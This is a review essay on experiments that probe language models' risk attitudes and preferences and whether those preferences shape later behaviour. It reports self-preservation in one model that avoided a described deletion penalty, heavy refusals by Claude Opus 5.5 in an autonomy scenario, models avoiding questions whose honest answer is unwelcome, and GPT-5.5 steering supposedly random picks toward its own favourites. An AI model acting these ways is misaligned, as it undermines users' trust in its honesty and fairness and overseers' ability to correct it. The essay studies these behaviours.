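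The test could still mislead if the model mistakes the mirror for a lottery, as some of Oprea's participants probably did, so the experimenter should ask how many tokens it would receive from the mirror. The word "average" in the mirror prompt also indicates what to calculate. A model that calculates for the mirror but guesses for the gamble could switch at 10 for the mirror and 8 for the gamble without having any attitude to risk. Stating the expected value of 10 tokens in both prompts would remove that difference.

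### From 7.57 tokens to 9.49

Mikaelson and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what language models do as they get better at such tasks. They gave the 20-token gamble described earlier to fifteen OpenAI models, covering three sizes and five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The rise from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to a risk-neutral 9.49 for GPT-5.6 occurred among the full-size models.

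The smaller models approached neutrality less steadily. The mini version rose from 7.23 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while the nano version fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Random slips are unlikely to explain the trend. The sure amounts are spread evenly around the gamble's expected value, and Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the amount at which a model would take the sure option half the time, rather than counting safe choices. Slips that are equally common in both directions hardly change that estimate, because the model still chooses the option it favours in most of the 50 trials.

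Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts in one prompt instead of one per prompt, and when they explained their reasoning before answering. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, both formats make it easier to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount. They hypothesize that newer models give stable answers because they do this calculation whatever the format. If so, the stability would not be evidence of a settled attitude to risk.

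The effect of explaining supports this hypothesis better than the effect of the joint list does. The middle of a list from 5 to 15 is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value, so a model that tended to switch near the middle of any list, as some economists suspect people do, would look risk neutral without calculating anything. A list from 8 to 18 would distinguish this tendency from risk neutrality, because its middle is 13 while the gamble's expected value is still 10.

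Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalents of four recent models. They used 37 rewordings, including one in legal jargon and one in the style of a detective novel. Most prompts in another set of 31 had an extra sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a poker group would see the answer. The table gives the results in tokens, rounded to two decimal places. The first row is the spread between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the others are the largest gaps between versions. For rewordings and extra sentences, the gap excludes the most variable fifth of the versions.

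| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sure amounts shown jointly or separately | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Extra sentence | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

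Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper describes it as substantially more stable than the others. Its sensitivity to the order of the options is a format effect. Its sensitivity to extra sentences is harder to judge, because some of those sentences change what is at stake. One says that tokens convert to compute credits for the model, and another says that they have no use. An agent that cares what tokens are for could reasonably change its choices in response. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same certainty equivalent in at least four-fifths of the versions, so it is more stable than Claude Opus 5, but this may also mean that its choices depend little on what the tokens can do.

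### Departing from a known expected value

If newer models maximised expected value, the size of the stakes would not affect their choices. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times a given amount, from 10 dollars to 10 million dollars. The prompt stated each gamble's expected value, so the model did not need to calculate it.

Four models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at 10 dollars, but at 10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8 per cent below the expected value, so it would give up roughly 800,000 dollars on average to avoid the gamble. The gap grew from about 5 to 15 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Bad arithmetic can't easily explain this, since the result of the calculation was in the prompt.

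Growing caution of this kind does not in itself violate expected utility theory. Someone with logarithmic utility and 5 million dollars in savings would be almost neutral about the smallest gamble, but would accept about 9.14 million in place of the largest one, a discount of 9 per cent. A discount of 5 per cent on a gamble between 5 and 15 dollars is harder to explain this way, because someone with logarithmic utility would be that cautious only if they owned about 15 dollars.

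The other two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every stake. But in a separate test with bare dollar gambles, Llama 4's results implied a value of only about 123 dollars for an even chance of 400 dollars or nothing. The two tests differed in several ways, but stating the expected value in the first may have led Llama to base its choices on it. Llama's explanations for the bare gambles treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumed one, which varied with the stakes. Its choices therefore seem to reflect how it filled this gap in the question more than a hidden preference.

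The same study varied who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for a person whose preferences it had to estimate, or for another AI system. The table gives the certainty equivalents for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
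| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Since people tend to be risk averse, this caution could be a sensible estimate of what a person would want, and it need not reflect the model's own attitude to risk. But it shows that these five models do not choose by expected value alone, because their choices varied between gambles with the same numbers. Sonnet, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek did not reliably distinguish between recipients, even though the prompt asked them to consider what the recipient would want.

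Attaching a consequence to the tokens reliably shifted choices in 20 of the 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those shifts were towards the sure amount, the more cautious choice. In some versions, more tokens gave the recipient more processors, or steered its future answers more strongly towards helpful behaviour. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth 10 dollars. When the tokens determined how strongly Claude Opus 5 itself would be steered, its certainty equivalent fell by about one token, to 8. None of the consequences changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices.

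### When the numbers are part of a story

Mikaelson and colleagues then put the gambles into realistic scenarios. Most models were close to risk neutral in most scenarios, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one of the six, it had to choose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus calculated that the gamble averaged 45 decisions but chose the guaranteed 14. Its stated reasons were that it did not value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors. In the same scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average of 45 was higher.

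Opus's choice may not be about risk. A certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only if the agent wants more of whatever the gamble offers, and Opus's explanation suggests that it does not want more autonomy. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice, so an experimenter could check this one by offering Opus a choice between a sure 14 and a sure 45. If Opus takes the 14, its choice between the sure amount and the gamble reflects its view of autonomy and reveals little about its attitude to risk.

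Expected value can also be ambiguous. In the scenario that made the most models cautious, a pension fund can earn a fixed annual return for ten years or take an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent. The average annual return of the gamble is 7 per cent. But its expected final value is

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

times the original sum, which is equivalent to a fixed return of 8 per cent. A model that maximises average returns should therefore switch to the fixed return at 7 per cent, and one that maximises average final wealth should switch at 8. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies, mostly in this scenario, that used compound growth or some other quantity in place of the plain average. Their first check had wrongly flagged these as miscalculations. Even a model that never makes an arithmetic error has to settle what to calculate.

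Some scenarios gave the worse outcome a further consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In the three of these that Mikaelson and colleagues examined, choices were far from risk neutral but very stable. Changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1 to 6 per cent of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs. In three scenarios where choices were cautious but no further consequence was stated, it moved by 15 to 24 per cent. In a scenario about agriculture, most of the change came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt.

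These cases complicate the hypothesis that stability comes from calculating expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that any single rule will produce stable choices, such as "take the higher average" or "never risk closing the bridge". If so, stability shows that a model has settled on a rule, but not which rule or why. Avoiding the gamble here isn't an error, because the average payoff leaves out the consequences of closing the bridge.

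Claude Opus 5.5 did not fit the trend towards neutrality, because it often refused to answer. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Any certainty equivalent calculated from its remaining answers would depend heavily on which prompts it answered.

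### What the older models got wrong

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families to find out why the older models departed from expected value more often. They collected all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and had two other models classify the explanations in them.

Miscalculation accounted for at most 5 per cent of these replies in every model outside the GLM family, and at most 11 per cent within it. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of these replies, and that value was rarely wrong. The older models usually identified the option with the higher expected value but chose the other because of details in the scenario. Newer models were more likely to ignore the scenario. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored it rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o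 to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's models are a partial exception. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 54 per cent of its replies, and GPT-5.6 in 94 per cent. The rise from 7.57 to 9.49 tokens comes from OpenAI models, so a failure to calculate may explain more of the early caution in this family than in others. Models can also calculate more easily when they write out an explanation, as they did in these scenarios, than when they give a one-word answer, so the scenario findings don't rule out a failure to calculate as the cause of caution in the bare token gamble.

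### A game with an infinite expected value

A model that relies on calculating expected value gets no usable answer in the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The prize is 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Since a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value, making it infinite. Yet people will usually pay only a small amount to play.

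In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to state, as a number, the most they would pay. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite bid, and the median was 10 dollars. On this evidence alone, the models look about as cautious as people.

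The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to 21 dollars. This makes the game worse, because it removes the largest prizes and adds nothing. But 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the new expected value. Since at least half had bid 10 dollars or less for the original game, at least 12 models must have bid roughly twice as much or more for the worse one.

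This is hard to reconcile with a stable attitude to risk, because someone cautious enough to pay only 10 dollars for the full game should not pay 21 for part of it. More likely, the models switched methods. They used the expected value when it was finite and gave some other number when it was infinite, perhaps one they had learned from discussions of the puzzle. They could also have bid low because they misunderstood the original game, and asking them for the prize after ten tails would help to detect that.

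Other changes had similar effects. About half the models bid the maximum of 100 dollars per game when told that they had 10,000 dollars and could play 100 times at the same price. Huang and colleagues also added an instruction to imagine being human. At a temperature of zero, this raised the number of humanlike response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but most patterns did not change.

### Does calculation uncover a preference or replace it?

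The move towards risk neutrality can be interpreted in two ways. Models may have favoured a higher average payoff all along, but older ones often failed to work out which option had it. Or newer models may have learned to answer questions with probabilities and payoffs by comparing averages, whatever the payoffs are, in which case the calculation replaces any preference that might otherwise have guided the choice.

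Tests of rationality alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations. Tak and colleagues tested several families of models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four conditions that expected-utility theory requires. Models met these conditions more often when they could reason before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched between a gamble and a sure amount almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Its fitted utility function was nearly a straight line, and it showed little sign of misjudging probabilities or giving extra weight to losses.

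Any agent that ranks gambles by their average payoff satisfies all four conditions. So if reasoning leads a model to calculate averages, its scores will improve whether it cares about the payoffs or is just following a rule.

Qwen3-4B was less predictable when the calculation did not determine which option was better. Given a choice between a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a gamble with unknown odds, it strongly favoured the known chance. A model that treats the unknown odds as 50 per cent would calculate the same value for both gambles, so even a weak tendency to avoid unknown odds could decide every choice. How often the model chose the known chance therefore doesn't show how strong that tendency is.

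Qwen3-4B's risk neutrality was also easy to override. When the prompt asked it to simulate fear, the model almost never gambled, even when the gamble had a much higher expected value. The neutral answers therefore describe the model only under a prompt that leaves it free to calculate. The result doesn't show that the model lacks preferences of its own, since an actor can follow an instruction to act afraid and still have them.

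Some evidence supports the idea that calculation uncovers a preference. Early OpenAI models moved towards risk neutrality when they could explain their reasoning, as they should if they favoured the option with the higher average but had trouble identifying it. However, the instruction to explain may also have suggested that they should choose by expected value. Two other results fit the idea poorly. Older models in other families calculated correctly and then chose the option with the lower average. In the stakes experiment, recent models became more cautious as the sums grew, even though they had the expected value available.

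The evidence for replacement is strongest in models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the same answer whoever received the tokens and whatever the tokens could do. GPT-3.5 divided its points by much the same rule whether the goods were food or money. A model that always takes the higher average does prefer it in the thin sense of preference, and the rule is part of that disposition. Replacement matters if someone wants to infer from the choices that the model favours the tokens themselves, or what they can buy. Even GPT-5.6 Sol does not always follow the rule, since it was cautious with large sums and with the pension fund.

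A small change to the token gamble would help separate the two interpretations. Suppose a bus ticket costs 8 tokens, and tokens have no other use. A sure 8 tokens will buy the ticket, while an even chance of 20 or nothing will buy it only half the time. An agent that wants the ticket should take the sure 8 over the gamble, but prefer the gamble to a sure 7, which buys nothing. A model that only compares averages will take the gamble both times, because its average of 10 tokens is more than 7 or 8. The scenarios with the bridge and the bank suggest that some models would respond to the difference, at least when the prompt states the consequence plainly.

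## Choices that need no arithmetic, and whether they predict behaviour

The bus-ticket test would still require a model to compare amounts. A simpler way to avoid numerical errors is to leave out the numbers. A model choosing between writing a poem and troubleshooting a printer doesn't have to interpret probabilities or calculate an average. If numerical errors cause most of the inconsistency in choices between gambles, choices between tasks should be more consistent, and any remaining inconsistency must have another cause.

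Consistency also depends on how much the options differ in value to the model. A model that strongly favours writing poems over writing bomb-making instructions will almost always choose the poems, however bad it is at arithmetic. A fair comparison of cycle rates between tasks and gambles would need the tasks to differ in value about as much as the gambles do.

A real preference should also show up in what a model does later. If a model ranks one charity above another, it might recommend the higher-ranked one to users, refuse fewer requests that involve it, or work harder when that charity would benefit.

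### Choosing a task, then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and start the one they chose in the same reply. The models came from ten developers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One experiment offered a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Choosing between 20 temperature conversions and 40 requires no arithmetic, although doing them does.

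For each model and task, Wang and colleagues fitted the curve

P(shorter) = σ(a + b·log₂T),

where T is the average length of the model's output for the shorter list, in word fragments. They averaged each curve over a range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model picks the shorter list 80 per cent of the time for tedious tasks and 50 per cent for creative ones, the gap is 0.3. This separates an aversion to tedium from a general liking for short answers.

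The gap tended to grow with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. With so few models, the second correlation could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and covered nine categories, such as relationship advice and troubleshooting. Wang and colleagues created the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, by letting models write freely and then generating questions that could have prompted those texts. A third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering nine sectors of the economy.

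Nearly every model liked leisure questions most, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgements. Wang and colleagues report these preferences as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top one over the bottom one about 97 per cent of the time.

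The models also agreed with one another. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was 0.79 across question categories and 0.53 across professional sectors.

### Format errors without numbers

When Wang and colleagues had models choose between questions, more capable models showed fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Mazeika and colleagues had found a similar trend for stated preferences. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. Preference strength is the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from one half, so a model that favours one option 80 to 20 in every pair scores 0.3.

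Favouring options in one position can cause much of the cycling. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would form as many cycles as a model that chose at random. On professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which means odds of 257 to 1 that it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks. The average size of the bias on these tasks, whichever position it favoured, was 417 points for models that never reason and 101 for the rest.

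Without the models that had strong leans, the correlation between capability and cycling was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, since a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But a lean towards the first option doesn't show which tasks a model favours, so the filtered figures are more useful for separating preferences from errors. The results for preference strength are more reliable, because the fitted probabilities already exclude the lean.

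The answer format can matter too. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, from designing a deep-sea creature to creating a pandemic virus, without having to perform them. They replied either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The format did not affect whether a model rated a task above or below doing nothing, but it often affected the size of the rating, and some of the differences were too large to be sampling error. Arithmetic cannot explain these differences. However, the formats differed in more than layout, since in free text the models had more room to reason and often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked.

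The same experiment offered sequences of two tasks. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can want one cup of coffee but not two.

### Does the model have a stake?

Wang and colleagues argue that their method reveals preferences because the models have to do the tasks they choose. Economists use the same principle when they pay participants according to their choices, which gives participants a reason to answer honestly. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off replies to professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

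The design has a clear advantage over asking about kayaks and asteroids, because a model that picks a question and then answers it has acted on its choice. But paying people works because they already care about money. Converting 160 temperatures takes a person an afternoon. It takes a model more computation, and we don't know whether that matters to the model. We can't find out from the choice, because a model that did not care would still have to pick a question.

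Varying the amount of work would make the test more demanding. An experimenter could offer a choice between 20 temperature conversions and 5 metaphors, then raise the number of metaphors until the model switches to the conversions. If the model switched at the same number when the wording and order of the options changed, that number would measure how much creative work the model will take on to avoid a tedious task.

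### Preferring a task or finding it easier

A model might choose a task because it is good at it. The choice would then reflect the model's ability as well as its tastes, so competence would again be a confound, though in a new form.

This explanation could apply to the tedious tasks because, unlike the creative ones, they have right answers. Suppose a model converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting the whole list right is 45 per cent with 80 items and 20 per cent with 160, so a model that favours error-free work has a reason to pick the shorter list. Writing more metaphors carries no such risk, so a model that appears to avoid tedium could instead be avoiding mistakes.

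Ease could explain several other results. Leisure questions call for the kind of text that models produce when left to themselves, and presumably produce most easily. The models preferred well-written questions, which are easier to understand. Product recommendations may require recent information that a model lacks. Some professional tasks depend on reference files that the models did not have when they started, and sectors with many such tasks could rank low for that reason. Ease could also explain the agreement between models, because models with similar training should find similar things easy.

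But ease does not fit everything. More capable models should make fewer mistakes on long lists, so if mistakes were the reason for avoiding them, the tedium gap should shrink with capability. Instead it grew. (More capable models might also be better at foreseeing their mistakes, which would weaken this argument.)

Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, such as when the asker wants reassurance but the facts do not support it. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect while holding constant 14 other features, including the question's ambiguity and the expertise it required. A question that a model labelled high on this feature still scored 310 Elo points lower than one it labelled low, so the model would choose it in only about one comparison in seven. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this gap, although the models' labels measure difficulty only roughly.

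According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a model can have radically different preferences when it adopts a different persona. Playing a pirate presumably does little to change how hard it is for the model to write Roman numerals, so something other than difficulty would have to explain a large shift in its task choices.

A model might avoid long lists because it could make mistakes or because they are tedious. A preference for easy tasks is still a preference in the thin sense, and choosing what one does well is not an error. But the two explanations predict different results if a program corrects the model's mistakes while the model still has to write out every item. The model should become more willing to take long lists if it was avoiding mistakes, but the program should make little difference if it was avoiding tedium.

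### Points against penalties

An experimenter can also make a model give something up, instead of offering it a pair of tasks. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points. In five versions of the game, it added that picking 3 would bring a penalty, such as more human oversight, less computing power or deletion. Its severity ran from 0 to 10, with 50 trials at each level. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The numbers are simple enough that calculation errors should hardly matter.

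A model that cares about both points and penalties should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and stop picking it when the penalty becomes severe. Mikaelson and colleagues found a clear trade-off in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, a weak one in 17, and none in 26. Claude Opus 4.1 largely ignored every penalty except deletion, which it avoided as soon as the severity rose above zero.

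These counts probably understate how orderly the choices were. In the deletion scenario, GPT-4o's choices ranged from always picking one option to never picking it, but the trade-off counted as weak because the share of trials in which it picked that option did not change steadily from one level to the next. With 50 trials per level, chance typically moves a share near one half by about 7 percentage points, which is enough to interrupt a steady trend.

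The 26 combinations without a trade-off don't show that those models lack preferences either. A model that always picks 3 is consistent and is following the prompt's instructions. It may also have ignored the threat of deletion because it didn't believe the threat. No model faced a real penalty, so the game tests how a model responds to a description of deletion, which may differ from how it would respond to actual deletion.

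### General principles and imagined cases

The same objection applies to *Alignment Revisited*, in which Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in particular cases. For example, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into one person, or into two. Across 23 principles, the share of answers that followed a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the particular cases for GPT-4.1, and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

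Gu and colleagues call the answers to the specific cases "revealed preferences". Wang and colleagues object that these cases are hypothetical too, because the model does not control a car and has no reason to think it does. The comparison is between two kinds of stated preference, one abstract and one detailed.

Some of the gaps may not be contradictions. One general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner. The particular case tells the model that it is Peter, who earns 80,000 dollars, and asks which of two women he likes. A model can have a view about people in general and still think that Peter is an exception. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to such role-play and to treating a forced choice between "he" and "she" for an engineer as evidence of gender bias.

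Games allow a closer comparison between answers and moves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict outcomes in the final round of several games. A final round has no later moves to anticipate, so poor planning cannot explain a wrong prediction. Predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in the model's own payoff. Differences in the other player's payoff and in the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

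### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so an earlier answer could not influence a later one. They tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of recipients five times and also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

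They then asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are weaker evidence about conduct than they look. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question when the options are charities, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. A model that judges which charity does more good could use that judgement to answer both. The results still show that the ranking carries over to advice that could affect where real money goes.

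Refusals are more independent evidence, because a refusal does not rank anything. All five models more often refused questions involving recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A shared cause is still possible, since a controversial organisation could both rank low and trigger a rule against giving advice.

To test whether preferences affected the quality of work, Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. In the larger of two question sets, with 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. But the effect was very small. One of these models answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. A third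 model tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, and two showed no clear relationship.

The models also worked on longer tasks that required tools, including 53 general assistant tasks and 16 computer-security challenges. Their success did not depend detectably on whether the money would go to one of their five favourite recipients or one of their five least favourite. But the test could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the reading questions. The 53 assistant tasks, with five attempts per recipient, gave 1,325 attempts for each group of recipients. If the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time, chance could easily produce a gap of one or two percentage points.

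Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of the models' preferences on their work, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that were never strong enough to affect it. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had time to think about who benefits.

### Offering a model what it prefers

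*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, tests more directly whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, or adopting different policies. Each model's choices produced its own ranking of the outcomes.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the prompts. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first condition in each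 row, excluding ties.

| What the two prompts offered or said | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" one | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

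The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which allows for a small effect but not one as large as that of simple urging. The effect of urging also shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell, though some of the improvement was length, with failure reports growing by about 66 words. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. An offer to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

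Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings like these do not amount to desires that motivate a model. Their findings are good evidence against one strong reading of "the model prefers A", on which the preference drives whatever the model does, but they don't refute the thin reading. A human translator may care far more about pandas than tax policy and still translate equally well for both causes, because she always does her job properly.

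The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman treat this as a response to an outside cue, because they picked the harmful causes themselves rather than taking them from each model's ranking. But a model that would choose no outcome over a harmful one has a preference in the thin sense, and its work here was consistent with that preference. Many of the dispreferred outcomes in the main test, however, were still good, such as saving people the model ranked lower. Training to avoid helping with harm could explain why a bad outcome made the work worse while a good one did not improve it.

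### Picks that should have been random

Preferences had a larger effect in an experiment that asked for random choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate how much they liked 100 leisure activities, from hikes to hunting trips. In a new conversation, a group of friends asked the model to settle an argument by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 more often picked the activities it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it was picked.

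Language models are bad at making random choices unaided, so some bias could be a performance error, but that would not explain why the bias follows the ratings. Betley and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 a tool that returned the time to the microsecond. The model could have chosen fairly by checking whether the last digit was odd or even, but it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them, so the correlation fell only to 0.53. With a tool that tossed a coin, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14.

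The bias persisted after the experimenters had supplied the missing ability, which is the kind of evidence that a separate test for errors should provide. It is less certain what the ratings measure, because GPT-5.5's picks also had a correlation of 0.80 with its ratings of how good each activity would be for the user. The model may have been steering the friends towards what it thought best for them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting, but they may still have had preferences and followed the instruction to ignore them.

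In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models tried more times to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but effort leads to the outcome more directly in the transfer task. Another attempt at a transfer may get the money to the recipient, whereas a better essay helps only if it wins a competition and the sponsor then pays. The experiments also used different models. Giving the same models both tasks, with the same recipients, would show which difference matters.

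## Whether choices alone can separate error from preference

GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks favoured the leisure activities it had rated higher. It may have been steering the group of friends on purpose, or it may have tried to choose fairly and failed. More picks of the same kind could not show which explanation is right, because each combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and both combinations lead to the same picks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem affects all behaviour, however much of it we observe.

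### Three accounts of the same answers

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy* π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A goal is a function R that assigns a value to each action in each situation. A *planner* p is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. A goal and a planner explain the policy if p(R) = π.

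Suppose a model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. The table gives three pairs that explain these answers.

| Account | Value of tea, coffee, water | How the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3, 2, 1 | Picks the drink it values more |
| Perfectly failing | −3, −2, −1 | Picks the drink it values less |
| No goal | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list: tea, coffee, tea |

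The second model likes water best and never picks it. No choice between these drinks could tell the three models apart.

Every goal fits every behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. More data does not help, since the proof already assumes that we know what the agent would do in every situation.

### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest account does not rule out the perfectly failing agent, absurd as it may seem, because all three accounts in the table are about as simple as an account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a goal and planner. Any pair that explains a policy also generates it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three accounts need only that program and a few extra lines. For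 the competent agent, the extra lines give a value of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest value.

We also cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program. A short ordering may capture a real pattern in a model's choices, but it is equally short whether we read it from best to worst or from worst to best.

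Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the account we would accept as correct is usually longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include where the agent goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include such details. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the result about opposite goals does not depend on it.

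A good objection to the account with no goal is that if the shortest program for the policy stores a value for each drink and compares the values, then the "fixed list" contains that comparison, and the model has values after all. But this objection depends on how the program works, which the choices do not reveal.

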